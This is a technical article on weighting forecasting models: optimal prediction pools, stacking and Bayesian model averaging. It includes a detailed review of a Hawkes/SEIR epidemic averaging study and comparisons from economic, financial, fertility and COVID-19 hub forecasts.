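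When the checks fail, the best remedy is to improve the models. Yao and colleagues would ideally merge them into one larger model. For the coin, this means treating the probability of heads as an unknown parameter. With a uniform prior, the forecast after 206 heads in 400 tosses would be 0.515. But it can be very hard to build one model containing both an SEIR model and a Hawkes process.

The forecaster can instead keep the models and choose weights that make the mixture forecast well. Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed this for predictive distributions in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, studied its properties. The weights of an optimal pool maximise

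$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k),$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. As Steel explains, this is equivalent to minimising the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the true process.

The weights are easy to calculate because the log score has a single peak as a function of the weights, apart from possible ties. One method starts with equal weights. For each past period, the forecaster calculates each model's share of the mixture's density at the outcome. Each model's average share becomes its new weight, and the forecaster repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. Geweke and Amisano found the weights for six models and 7,324 days in 0.22 seconds with standard software.

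#### Why a poor model can earn weight

A model with a low log score can still be useful if it does well when the others do badly. Suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.2 in 90 of 100 periods but 0.001 in the other ten, while model B always gives 0.1. Model B has the lower total log score, but it does much better in the ten periods when A does badly.

| Forecast | Density in 90 periods | Density in 10 periods | Total log score |
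| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.001 | −213.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −230.3 |
| Optimal pool, 0.81 on A and 0.19 on B | 0.181 | 0.020 | −193.0 |

BMA would give B a weight of about one in 12 million. The optimal pool gives B a weight of 0.19 and scores 21 points more than A, because B prevents the very low densities in the ten bad periods.

With two models, B gets some weight whenever B's density divided by A's averages more than 1 over the record. Here the ratio is 0.5 in 90 periods and 100 in the other ten, so the average is 10.45. B can pass this test even if A forecasts better nearly all the time, because the ratio can't fall below zero but can be very large in a few periods.

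With three or more models, the model with the highest log score can get no weight in the pool that maximises the log score. In an example from Geweke and Amisano, one model gives two outcomes a density of 0.4 each, a second gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives them 1.0 and 0.1. The first has the best log score of the three, but an equal mixture of the other two gives both outcomes a density of 0.55.

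The weights are therefore a poor measure of each model's contribution. Geweke and Amisano combined six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, three of which received weight. When they removed the model with the largest weight and chose the weights again, the total log score fell by 16 points. It fell by 31 when they instead removed the model with the smallest of the three weights, presumably because the other two could not replace what it added.

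### Stacking

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 as a way to combine point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to predictive distributions. Their objective has the same form as the one for an optimal pool, but it replaces the one-step density with the leave-one-out density $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$, where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except $y_i$. To avoid refitting every model for each observation, they fit each model once and reweight its parameter draws to approximate leaving one observation out.

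For time-ordered data, a forecaster should use the stored one-step densities instead, so that no forecast relies on later outcomes. Log-score stacking is then the same as an optimal pool.

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a regression with 15 relevant variables. Each of the 15 candidate models used only one of them, so all were wrong. With samples of 5 to 200 observations, stacking generally gave the best log scores of the seven methods compared. In a second test, the candidates included the true regression. Nearly every method found it with large samples, but BMA did not. They attribute its failure to the priors for the coefficients.

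Stacking also handles duplicate models better than BMA. Adding a copy of a model to the set doesn't change the best mixture, because the copy provides no new forecast.

Recent work applies stacking to new kinds of models and lets the weights vary. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) replaces BMA weights with stacking for statistical models built from written descriptions, because BMA can concentrate the weight on too few of them. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) combines three models with weights that depend on the star's properties. The weights have their own posterior distribution, so uncertainty about them carries through to the final estimate. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) uses a related method that weights forecasting models by how well they have predicted under similar conditions.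 An epidemic forecaster could use such a method to give one model more weight while cases are rising and another while they are falling, but would need enough data from both phases.

Some researchers calculate several sets of weights. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) compares stacking with Pseudo-BMA and its bootstrap version. *ELISA* (2026) describes a toolkit for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra that computes the quantities needed for both BMA and stacking, and recommends considering stacking when predictive accuracy is the main goal.

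### Errors in the fitted weights

Fitted weights contain estimation error because they are based on a limited number of outcomes. In the coin example, the optimal pool matches the observed share of heads as closely as it can. With 206 heads in 400 tosses, it puts 0.575 on the 0.6 model and gives heads a probability of 0.515. With 12 heads in 20 tosses, it puts all the weight on the 0.6 model, while BMA gives that model 0.84. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the optimal pool puts all its weight on one model about half the time.

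The next table shows how much each method loses on the next toss, on average, compared with the true probability of 0.5.

| Tosses so far | BMA | Optimal pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

BMA gets worse with more data, while the optimal pool improves. Equal weights are optimal here only because the two models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

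Errors in the weights often lower the log score only slightly, because the score is nearly flat around its maximum. In the five-period example, the best fixed weight on A is 0.60, but it scores only 0.03 points more than equal weights. For the S&P 500 models, choosing the weights each day from past data gave a total log score over 29 years that was only 3 points below that of the best weights chosen in hindsight.

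In short records, the forecaster can pull the weights towards equality by adding a penalty to the objective:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log w_k.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a stronger pull. With 12 heads in 20 tosses, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the weight on the 0.6 model from 1 to 0.64. The penalty stays the same size as outcomes accumulate, so its influence on the weights fades.

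Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, use a prior on the weights for the same purpose. They choose the weights using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the whole forecast distribution and the outcome and is less sensitive than the log score to a single extreme miss.

They tested the method on 3,000 simulated epidemics, combining a compartmental model, another Bayesian model and two standard time-series models. Each epidemic lasted 35 weeks, and the forecasts began in week 6. With a strong prior in favour of equal weights, their method had better average scores than BMA and equal weights in most weeks. With a weak prior it did less well on average, but its PIT histogram was closer to flat. The strong prior seems to have helped mainly by avoiding a few very bad forecasts, since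 the weak-prior version was among the best when they compared median scores.

### When BMA is still a good choice

According to Yang and Zhu, some statisticians would call the extreme weights in the coin example "user error" because the forecaster left the true model out of the set. Adding a model with a 0.5 probability of heads does fix the example. With 206 heads in 400 tosses and equal prior probabilities, BMA would give that model a weight of 0.997. Yang and Zhu reply that a good method shouldn't be so sensitive to a missing model, which is a fair objection when nobody knows what the missing model is.

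BMA also works well when one model is nearly right. No mixture can score better on average than the true process, so a mixture can improve on the best model by at most the gap between that model and the true process. If the gap is 0.001 points per period, even a perfect mixture would gain at most 0.2 points over 200 periods, and errors in fitted weights could easily lose more than that.

BMA has an advantage when there are few data, because its weights start at the prior probabilities and usually move away from them gradually. There is also still a limit on how far its log score can fall behind the best model's. By contrast, Geweke and Amisano found that the fitted weights in their two-model pools fluctuated violently at the start of the record.

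A health agency with three weeks of daily counts has about 20 outcomes, too few to fit weights reliably unless they are pulled strongly towards equal values. BMA or equal weights would be safer at that stage. After several months, the agency could compare the running log scores of BMA and a penalised pool that uses only past data. If the pool scores several points higher than every individual model and the models fail their calibration tests, the agency should switch to the pool while it develops better models.

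## A full application: two epidemic models run side by side

Temfack and Wyse fitted a Hawkes process and an SEIR model to the same case counts with SMC² and combined them using weights that changed at every observation. They tested the combination on three simulated epidemics and on Irish influenza and COVID-19 data. It often had the smallest forecast error, but usually by very little, and the tests cannot show whether the changing weights did better than equal weights would have.

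The study first appeared in 2025, and the results below come from the January 2026 version. Temfack and Wyse still cited the study as a preprint in their mpox paper, published in May 2026.

### The Hawkes model

Researchers also use Hawkes processes for earthquakes, crime and social media. The basic version assumes an infinite population, as *Using a latent Hawkes process for epidemiological modelling* explains. Temfack and Wyse use a version with a finite population, in which the expected number of cases on day $t$ is

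$$\lambda_H(t) = \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{s<t} y_s}{N}\right)\left[\mu + R_t \sum_{s<t} y_s\, \omega(1-\omega)^{t-s-1}\right].$$

Here $y_s$ is the number of cases on day $s$, $N$ is the population, $\mu$ is the expected number of imported cases, and $R_t$ is the reproduction number. The first bracket is the share of people who have not yet been infected. The parameter $\omega$ controls how quickly the influence of past cases fades. With $\omega = 0.2$, yesterday's cases have a weight of 0.2, cases from the day before have a weight of 0.16, and so on. The weights sum to one, and the average delay between a case and the cases it causes is $1/\omega$ = 5 days.

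Suppose a town of 50,000 people has had 5,000 cases in total, including 40 a day for the past month. Then 90% of the town is still susceptible, and the weighted sum of past cases is about 40. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and there are no imported cases ($\mu = 0$), the model's expected number of cases today is 0.9 × 1.5 × 40 = 54. Temfack and Wyse set $\mu$ to zero in all their tests because their SEIR model has no imported cases.

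### The SEIR model

The SEIR model moves people between its four groups at random. If $I$ people are infectious, then on each day:

- each susceptible person becomes exposed with probability $1 - e^{-\beta_t I/N}$;
- each exposed person becomes infectious with probability $1 - e^{-\sigma}$;
- each infectious person recovers or dies with probability $1 - e^{-\gamma}$.

The transmission rate $\beta_t$ changes over time, while $1/\sigma$ and $1/\gamma$ are the average lengths of the latent and infectious periods. With 45,000 susceptible people, 200 infectious people and a transmission rate of 0.25, each susceptible person has a 0.1 per cent chance of infection, so about 45 people become exposed. They enter the case count on the day they become infectious.

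The reproduction number is $R_t = \beta_t/\gamma$. If $\beta_t = 0.25$ per day and the infectious period lasts six days on average, $R_t$ is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, the same as in the Hawkes example.

### What the two models share

In both models, the reproduction number $R_t$ changes by a random step each day, and the forecaster estimates the typical step size from the data. Both models also account separately for people who can no longer catch the disease, so $R_t$ means the same thing in each and the forecaster can average the two values.

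The Hawkes model estimates the reproduction number from reported counts alone and always gives the most weight to the previous day, although newly infected people usually need some time to become infectious. The SEIR model includes this delay, but its estimate depends on the length of the infectious period. With a transmission rate of 0.25 per day, the reproduction number is 1 if people stay infectious for four days and 2 if they stay infectious for eight. Case counts are often not enough to distinguish between such combinations of transmission rate and infectious period, especially when transmission changes abruptly.

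Each model then adds negative binomial reporting noise with its own value of $\phi$, the parameter that lets counts vary more than under a Poisson distribution. The mean is $\lambda_H(t)$ in the Hawkes model and the number of people who became infectious that day in the SEIR model. Temfack and Wyse assume that every case is reported without delay, though they note that a forecaster could add underreporting and delays.

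### Adding parameter uncertainty to sequential averaging

Temfack and Wyse cite four studies from 2012 to 2016 that used particle filters to update BMA weights as data arrived. None was about epidemics, and such methods typically treat each model's parameters as known. Researchers had applied BMA to infectious disease models with unknown parameters, but mostly with MCMC methods that need the complete dataset.

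Fixing the parameters makes the weights harder to interpret. An SEIR model may forecast badly with a four-day infectious period but well with an eight-day one. If the period were fixed at four days, the model's weight would fall because of one wrong number, and the forecaster might conclude that the whole model was wrong. SMC² avoids this by averaging each model's forecasts over many parameter values.

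In the simulations, Temfack and Wyse used 400 parameter draws per model and 200 state particles per draw. For the Irish data, they used 500 parameter draws per model and 1,000 state particles per draw. After each resampling, they moved every parameter draw five times.

They gave the models equal prior probabilities and used a window of one step, so each model's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the latest count. They chose this window after preliminary simulations, which they do not show, and report that it gave slightly better predictions than weights based on the full record.

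### Three simulated epidemics and two real ones

Each simulated epidemic lasted 100 days in a population of 50,000. The models learned from the first 79 days and then forecast the other 21 without any new data. An SEIR process generated the data in scenarios A and B, and a Hawkes process generated the data in scenario C.

In scenario A, transmission changes smoothly. The reproduction number starts at about 4.6, falls to about 0.4 by day 50, and rises from 1.4 to about 2 during the forecast period. In scenario B, the number drops from 2.1 to 0.6 on day 41, stays there until day 80, and then climbs to about 1.7 by day 93, so the forecast starts just before a surge. In scenario C, the number is 1.5 for the first 30 days, declines until day 55, and stays at 0.8 after that.

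The influenza data are weekly counts from May 2022 to June 2024. Temfack and Wyse fitted the models to the first 94 weeks and forecast the next 14. Because the record covers two years, they replaced the SEIR model with an SEIRS model, which adds births and deaths and lets recovered people become susceptible again. The COVID-19 data are daily counts from 29 February to 18 December 2020, with a three-week forecast starting on 28 November.

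The study measures forecast accuracy in two ways. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the mean forecast and the observed count. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole forecast distribution. For one outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(u) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le u\}\right)^2 du,$$

where $F(u)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to $u$, and the second term is 1 if $y$ is at most $u$ and 0 otherwise. With simulated forecasts, the CRPS is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. If a forecast gives 90 and 110 cases a probability of one half each and 100 cases occur, its CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. A forecast that gave 110 cases with certainty would have a CRPS of 10, the same as its absolute error.

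Both measures are in cases, and lower is better. The table shows the errors for new cases over each forecast period.

| Data | Hawkes RMSE | SEIR RMSE | Averaged RMSE | Hawkes CRPS | SEIR CRPS | Averaged CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario A | 24.716 | 12.045 | 11.618 | 8.322 | 12.187 | 8.228 |
| Scenario B | 14.964 | 16.477 | 15.668 | 8.370 | 10.202 | 9.117 |
| Scenario C | 3.528 | 3.461 | 3.459 | 1.974 | 2.096 | 2.000 |
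| Influenza (SEIRS) | 63.791 | 88.958 | 58.258 | 33.286 | 41.330 | 27.865 |
| COVID-19 | 172.408 | 160.116 | 166.281 | 106.503 | 106.954 | 106.393 |

The averaged forecast had the lowest RMSE in three of the five tests and the lowest CRPS in three, and it was never the worst. The study's text reports a lower CRPS for the Hawkes model in scenario A, but its table, which is used here, shows a slightly lower CRPS for the averaged forecast.

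### How much averaging helped

Averaging gave a clear gain only for influenza, where its RMSE was 9 per cent lower than the better model's and its CRPS was 16 per cent lower. In scenario A, the gains were about 4 per cent in RMSE and 1 per cent in CRPS. The gains in RMSE for scenario C and in CRPS for COVID-19 were about 0.1 per cent or less. SMC² uses random draws, so another run could easily reverse differences this small, and Temfack and Wyse do not report repeated runs.

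The influenza result makes sense given how the two models behaved during training. The SEIRS model missed part of the sharp decline after the first wave and overestimated the second peak. The Hawkes model followed the counts more closely and received more weight when transmission changed rapidly. The forecast began during a steady decline, which is one of the easier times to predict an epidemic.

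Averaging was never the worst method, but this is not very impressive because it follows from the mathematics. Temfack and Wyse kept the weights fixed throughout each forecast, so the averaged forecast's RMSE could not exceed the weighted average of the two models' RMSEs, and the same holds for CRPS. Any fixed weights between zero and one, including equal weights, would guarantee this.

The ranking of the individual models sometimes depends on the measure. In scenario A, the Hawkes model's RMSE was twice the SEIR model's, but its CRPS was about a third lower. This is probably because a few of its simulated epidemics grew explosively, which would have pulled up the mean forecast while leaving most of the distribution at reasonable values. In scenario C, the Hawkes model had the highest RMSE even though a Hawkes process generated the data. The difference was only 2 per cent, so this may be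 chance.

### Where averaging failed

Neither model predicted the surge in scenario B. When the forecast began, the reproduction number had been 0.6 for more than five weeks, and the data showed no sign of a rise. Averaging cannot fix this, because the average of two forecasts that are both too low is also too low. The Hawkes model had the smallest errors, and the averaged forecast's errors fell between those of the two models on both measures.

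The observed counts still fell inside all three methods' 95 per cent intervals, which had become very wide. The intervals at least showed that a surge was possible, which a health agency looking only at the central forecast would have missed.

For COVID-19, the SEIR model had the lowest RMSE, about 4 per cent below that of the averaged forecast. Transmission changed during the three weeks, and none of the methods fully captured this. The methods' CRPS values differed by about half a per cent, so choosing between them would have made little practical difference. The Hawkes model's 95 per cent intervals were too narrow and contained 81 per cent of the outcomes, while the other two methods' intervals contained all of them.

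### Estimating the current reproduction number

Averaging looks more useful for estimating the reproduction number during the training period. In scenario A, the RMSE of these estimates was 0.18 for the averaged model, 0.29 for the Hawkes model and 0.37 for the SEIR model. In scenario B, the figures were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38, in the same order. In scenario C, the Hawkes model did best with 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the averaged model and 0.18 for the SEIR model.

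Averaging also corrected the overconfidence of the Hawkes model, whose 95 per cent intervals contained the true reproduction number on only 66 per cent of training days in scenario A and 54 per cent in scenario B. The averaged intervals contained it on 100 per cent of training days in A and 91 per cent in B.

Each of these daily estimates already uses that day's count, so they are weak evidence of how well the models forecast. When the models predicted the reproduction number over the next 21 days, the Hawkes model had the lowest RMSE and CRPS in all three scenarios.

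### Computing time

The full analysis, including forecasts, took about 28 minutes for scenario A, 68 minutes for scenario B and 37 minutes for scenario C on a desktop computer. Scenario B took longest because its abrupt drop in transmission left few plausible parameter draws, so the algorithm had to replace its set of draws more often. On a log scale, the drop on day 41 was more than 12 times the typical daily step in the priors.

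The influenza analysis took about 2 hours 20 minutes and the COVID-19 analysis about 8 hours. With 500 parameter draws and 1,000 state particles, moving every draw five times at the end of the 273-day COVID-19 training period requires about 680 million simulated steps per model. The same operation at the end of a simulated epidemic's training period requires about 32 million steps.

### What the tests can show about the weights

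The study has no equal-weight benchmark, which is a serious gap because a one-step window tends to keep two models' weights fairly close to equal. The published errors allow a rough check. The averaged forecast's RMSE cannot exceed the weighted average of the two models' RMSEs, so the Hawkes model's weight was at most about 0.54 in scenario B and at least about 0.50 for COVID-19. If both models missed in the same direction on most days, the true weights were close to these limits, and equal weights would have given nearly the same forecasts in these two tests. Adding the benchmark would have taken almost no extra computing, because the individual forecasts already existed.

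A one-step window is also not standard BMA, and it makes the weights depend heavily on a single day's count. Suppose that on the last day before the forecast, the Hawkes model expects 50 cases, the SEIR model expects 60, and $\phi$ is 0.1 in both. The Hawkes model then gets a weight of 0.60 if 40 cases occur and 0.33 if 80 occur. Both counts are well within ordinary noise, yet the resulting weight would apply to the next three weeks. Daily counts also often follow a weekly reporting pattern, so the weights may depend on the weekday the forecast starts.

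The tests therefore don't show how BMA with full-history weights would have performed. Temfack and Wyse's preliminary runs suggest it would have done slightly worse, but without the results we cannot judge the size of the difference or how closely those runs resembled the final scenarios. The study also reports no log scores, the measure for which BMA has its guarantee.

Another weakness is that each series has only one forecast start. A 21-day forecast gives 21 errors, but they all depend on the same parameter estimates and final weights. One unusual count just before the start could affect all of them, so the five series are closer to five independent observations than to about 100.

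In Temfack and Wyse's mpox paper, the model that forecast better depended on the starting date. They made two-week forecasts of US cases from nine dates in 2022 with an SEIR model and an autoregressive model, which predicts each count from earlier ones. The autoregressive model had the smaller average error from the first three dates, and the SEIR model from the other six. Over all nine dates, the autoregressive model still had the smaller average error, 42 cases a day compared with 45, because the errors in August were much larger than later ones.

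Interval coverage is also hard to judge from one forecast. Temfack and Wyse (2026) make this point about their own 14-day forecasts in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*. With 14 outcomes, one miss changes coverage by 7 percentage points. The same caution applies to the influenza test, where all 14 weekly counts fell inside the averaged forecast's intervals.

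Temfack and Wyse chose the priors for the starting transmission rate and reproduction number using the values that generated the data, which would be unknown in a real outbreak. In scenario B, for example, the true starting reproduction number was 2.1, and the Hawkes model's prior allowed only values from 1.8 to 2.1. An agency facing a new disease would need much wider priors, and its early estimates and weights would be less reliable.

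Neither of the two 2026 follow-up papers tests the averaging method again. The mpox paper focuses on faster computation, and the other estimates transmission between age groups with a single type of model. That model includes reporting delays, weekday effects and unreported infections, which both models in the averaging study leave out. Adding these features to both models and making a new forecast every week would be a much stronger test, especially if it also included equal weights and full-history BMA.

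## Comparing the weights with a single model and with equal weights

Over 46 years of US data, an equal-weight pool of three macroeconomic models forecast much better than BMA and better than any of the three models alone. In other studies, weights based on past performance gave better forecasts than equal weights for the Norwegian economy, US share returns and seasonal influenza, but worse ones for fertility rates.

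### What a fair comparison needs

Every method, including the use of a single model, has to set its weights before each outcome. Many studies compare a combination with "the best single model", which they identify only after scoring all the forecasts. A forecaster who wanted to rely on one model would have had to choose it at the start or switch to whichever had the best record so far. The best model in hindsight is still a useful but demanding benchmark.

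All methods must forecast the same outcomes on the same dates, and the study must score them in the same way. The choice of score can change the result. Squared error depends only on the central forecast, so it doesn't penalize a method whose intervals are too narrow.

The comparison also needs many forecast dates. Suppose one method's log score exceeds another's by 0.05 per period on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5. Even if the periods are independent, it takes 400 of them for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. Long-range forecasts need even more dates, because 20-year forecasts made in consecutive years share 19 years of events.

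Ideally, the weights should also use only the figures available at each date, because later revisions give them hindsight.

Studies often leave out an equal-weight benchmark, as Temfack and Wyse did with their Irish data and Hoogerheide and colleagues did with US GDP growth. In the US study, BMA's typical error was 0.718 percentage points, against 0.730 for the model that proved best of the six. Equal weights might have done worse, since they would have given a sixth of the weight to a random walk with a typical error of 1.650.

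### Three models of the US economy, 1966 to 2011

Amisano and Geweke used data from 1951 to 1965 only for the initial estimation of the DSGE model, the dynamic factor model and the VAR in changes. They then scored each model's joint one-quarter-ahead forecasts of seven series: growth in consumption, investment, income and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate (the main US short-term interest rate). They also used five extra series, including share prices and unemployment, to estimate the factor model, but scored it on the same seven.

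They compared each of the three models with BMA, an equal-weight pool and an optimal pool whose weights they recalculated every quarter using only past forecasts. The table shows total log scores. In the columns for shorter periods, BMA and the optimal pool start again from equal weights.

| Method | 1966–2011 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic factor model | −1083.86 | −540.66 | −437.97 | −105.23 |
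| DSGE model | −1097.03 | −559.74 | −436.55 | −100.75 |
| VAR in changes | −1122.43 | −609.05 | −410.87 | −102.50 |
| BMA | −1084.96 | −541.75 | −411.97 | −101.68 |
| Optimal pool, updated quarterly | −1043.41 | −529.97 | −407.58 | −104.73 |
| Equal weights | −1036.72 | −526.06 | −411.36 | −99.30 |

Over the full 184 quarters, equal weights scored 47 points higher than the best single model and 48 points higher than BMA. In a typical quarter, the equal-weight pool assigned about 30 per cent more density to the outcome than BMA did. BMA finished log 3, or 1.10 points, behind the factor model, the largest gap possible.

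The optimal pool scored 40 points higher than the factor model but nearly 7 lower than equal weights. In hindsight, the best fixed weights for the whole period were 0.32 on the factor model, 0.30 on the DSGE model and 0.38 on the VAR, which would have scored −1036.58. Equal weights came within 0.14 points of that score without using any data. They came so close partly by luck, because the best weights in the shorter periods were much less equal. For 1985 to 2007 they were 0.11, 0 and 0.89.

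#### The period when one model won

Those were calmer years for the US economy, and the VAR alone beat equal weights by only 0.49 points over 92 quarters. It would have been very hard to pick the VAR in advance, because at the end of 1984 it had the worst record of the three models, 68 points behind the factor model. A forecaster who picked the model with the best record would have chosen the factor model, which scored 27 points less than equal weights over the next 23 years.

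BMA made the same mistake, giving the factor model an average weight of 0.91 over the whole study and almost exactly one from 1985 onwards. The weight stayed that high because the VAR gained only 27 points on the factor model between 1985 and 2007, much less than the 68 points it had lost before.

BMA did much better when its weights were reset at the start of each period. Its scores for the three shorter periods sum to −1055.40, about 30 points better than BMA with a continuous record but still 19 points behind equal weights. This improvement depends on resetting the weights in 1985 and 2008, and nobody in 1985 knew that a long calm period had begun.

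The optimal pool did best in the calm period, beating equal weights by 3.8 points with an average weight of 0.94 on the VAR. From 2008 to 2011 it did worse than equal weights, BMA and two of the three models. It estimated its weights from at most 15 quarters, and it lost more points while those weights were poor than good weights could have gained.

#### Where the gain came from

The three models' log scores usually rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.9. Most of the differences between the models came from a few unusual quarters in which all three gave the outcome a low density. In many of the 12 worst quarters, one model gave the outcome a far higher density than the other two did. That was most often the factor model, though the DSGE model did best in the last quarter of 2008.

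The VAR forecast well in ordinary quarters and very badly in unusual ones, so combining it with the factor model protected against its large errors and kept some of its advantage in normal times.

Amisano and Geweke measured each model's contribution by removing it from the equal-weight pool. Removing the factor model lowered the pool's score by 32.1 points, removing the DSGE model lowered it by 12.1, and removing the VAR lowered it by 12.6, even though the VAR had the lowest score of the three. An equal mixture of just the DSGE model and the VAR would have scored about −1068.8, 15 points better than the factor model alone.

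The gain also depended on the models being different. When Amisano and Geweke added the VAR in levels, the four-model pools scored only slightly higher, because the two VARs' forecasts were much more alike than those of any other pair.

Calibration tests help explain why BMA did so badly. Amisano and Geweke tested each model's forecasts of each series, and 19 of the 21 tests rejected the model at the 5 per cent level. Large forecast errors were more common than the models implied, especially for the federal funds rate. BMA's weights were therefore probabilities calculated on the false assumption that one of the three models was right.

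These results come from one country and use revised data. Amisano and Geweke doubt that using the figures available at the time would change their main findings. The 48-point gap between equal weights and BMA seems too large for data revisions to explain, but revisions could matter for the 7-point gap between equal weights and the optimal pool.

### The euro area and Norway

In *Density forecast combinations*, McAdam and Warne dealt with revisions directly by using euro area data as they stood at each date. They combined three DSGE models with two VARs to forecast output growth and inflation, and compared fixed weights with prediction pools, BMA and dynamic model averaging. The study appeared as a European Central Bank working paper in 2020 and in a journal in 2024.

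Combinations gave better forecasts when their weights changed little and stayed positive for every model than when their weights changed a lot. This agrees with the US results, since BMA tends to move nearly all the weight to one model. But for inflation, the DSGE models did better overall than both the VARs and the combinations. If one group of models is clearly better for a series, averaging in the others can make the forecast worse.

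Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues (2010), in *Weights and Pools for a Norwegian Density Combination*, forecast Norwegian GDP and inflation with a large set of models. Weights based on past scores generally did better than the alternatives, and picking a single model generally gave poor forecasts.

They also found that logarithmic pools did better than linear ones. A logarithmic pool multiplies the models' densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. When the models disagree, it tends to give narrower forecasts than a linear pool, which may help when a linear pool would be too wide. Its drawback for a central bank that forecasts several series is that combining the joint forecasts and then reading off GDP can give a different answer from combining the GDP forecasts directly. Amisano and Geweke cite a 1981 theorem by McConway that, under mild conditions,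 only linear pools avoid this problem.

### Share returns and simulated breaks

In *Predictive gains from forecast combinations using time varying model weights*, Ravazzolo, van Dijk and Verbeek (2007) compared equal weights with two versions of BMA. One used the models' marginal likelihoods, and the other used only the density that each model gave to the latest outcome. The second version is the same as the one-period window that Temfack and Wyse used for epidemics.

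They forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2005 with two models, one based on economic and financial indicators and the other on the season. Mean squared errors over the 120 months were:

| Method | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Indicator model | 21.45 |
| Seasonal model | 20.04 |
| Equal weights | 20.55 |
| BMA, marginal likelihood | 20.33 |
| BMA, latest outcome only | 19.99 |
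| Time-varying regression weights | 19.84 |

Both versions of BMA beat equal weights, and the version with the short memory also narrowly beat the seasonal model. The differences are small (less than 3 per cent between equal weights and the better version of BMA) and, with 120 noisy monthly returns, could easily be due to chance.

The study's simulations give clearer results because Ravazzolo and colleagues repeated each 1,000 times. In most of them, the outcome depended on two predictors, and each model included only one. The first predictor had more than twice as much influence as the second, so the model that included it was better. After 240 periods of data, the models made 120 one-step forecasts.

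| Simulation | Better model | Equal weights | BMA, marginal likelihood | BMA, latest outcome only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated predictors | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Predictors with correlation 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Five models with unrelated predictors | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| The predictors' influence swaps | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.01 |

With unrelated predictors, the weaker model's mean squared error was 1.57, twice that of the better one, and BMA did well by giving it effectively no weight. Equal weights did even worse with five models, because 80 per cent of the weight went to four models with errors between 0.89 and 1.07.

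When the two predictors were closely related, the weaker model's error was only 0.77, and equal weights beat both models and both versions of BMA.

In the last simulation, the two predictors swapped influence just as the forecasts began. BMA with the full record kept almost all its weight on the model that had been better before the swap, and its error was 1.70. Equal weights gave a smaller error, and BMA using only the latest outcome did better still. This suggests that BMA's long memory hurts it more than weighting models by their forecasts does.

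When the predictors were unrelated, a regression of the outcome on the two forecasts had a lower error than any of these weights. Its error was about 0.61, close to the 0.58 of a model that used both predictors. The regression gave both forecasts a weight near one and adjusted the constant, which in effect added their information together. A weighted average can't do this because its weights sum to one, so using more of one model's information means using less of the other's.

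### Fertility rates in 17 countries

In *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, Shang and Booth (2020) used six models to forecast birth rates one to 20 years ahead for every age from 15 to 49. Three of the models describe the whole age pattern at once, and three treat each age as a separate series. They derived the weights from forecasts and model fits for 1972 to 1991, then compared forecasts for a separate test period, 1992 to 2011.

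The "Bayesian" weights in this study came from BIC instead of one-step forecasts. Another method weighted each model in proportion to the inverse of its average past error. The table shows average absolute errors and interval scores, both multiplied by 100. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it, so lower is better. The first two columns are medians over the 20 horizons.

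| Method | Point error | Interval score | Interval score, 1 year ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.96 | 5.11 | 1.25 |
| Inverse-error weights | 0.96 | 5.11 | 1.26 |
| BIC weights | 1.10 | 5.70 | 0.96 |
| Best single model | 1.00 | 5.24 | 0.80 |

Equal weights gave point errors 4 per cent lower than the best single model and 13 per cent lower than the BIC weights. But their intervals were worse than those from BIC weights for the first three years, and worse than those of all six individual models one year ahead. The advantage of averaging grew with the horizon, probably because the models' errors differed more at longer horizons.

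Inverse-error weights were no better than equal weights because they were almost the same. In an example for England and Wales, they ranged only from 0.13 to 0.23 across the six models, compared with 0.17 for equal weights.

Shang and Booth attribute the poor result for the BIC weights to their reliance on past fit, which is a weak guide to forecast accuracy. This makes the study weaker evidence against BMA with running marginal likelihoods, since those weights depend on forecasts. The results at the longest horizons also rest on very few dates. Each country has only one 20-year forecast, and many of the countries had similar changes in fertility at the same time.

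### COVID-19 and influenza hubs

Forecasting hubs collect predictions from many research teams in a common format and publish a combined forecast, called an ensemble. A "trained" ensemble weights the teams by past performance, while an "untrained" one weights them equally.

Evan Ray and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly forecasts of cases and deaths. They concluded that an untrained ensemble, which used the median of the teams' forecasts at each probability level, was a good choice for public health officials. For example, if five teams put the upper end of their 95 per cent interval at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 cases, the ensemble would use 1,100. The single extreme forecast would raise the mean to 2,640.

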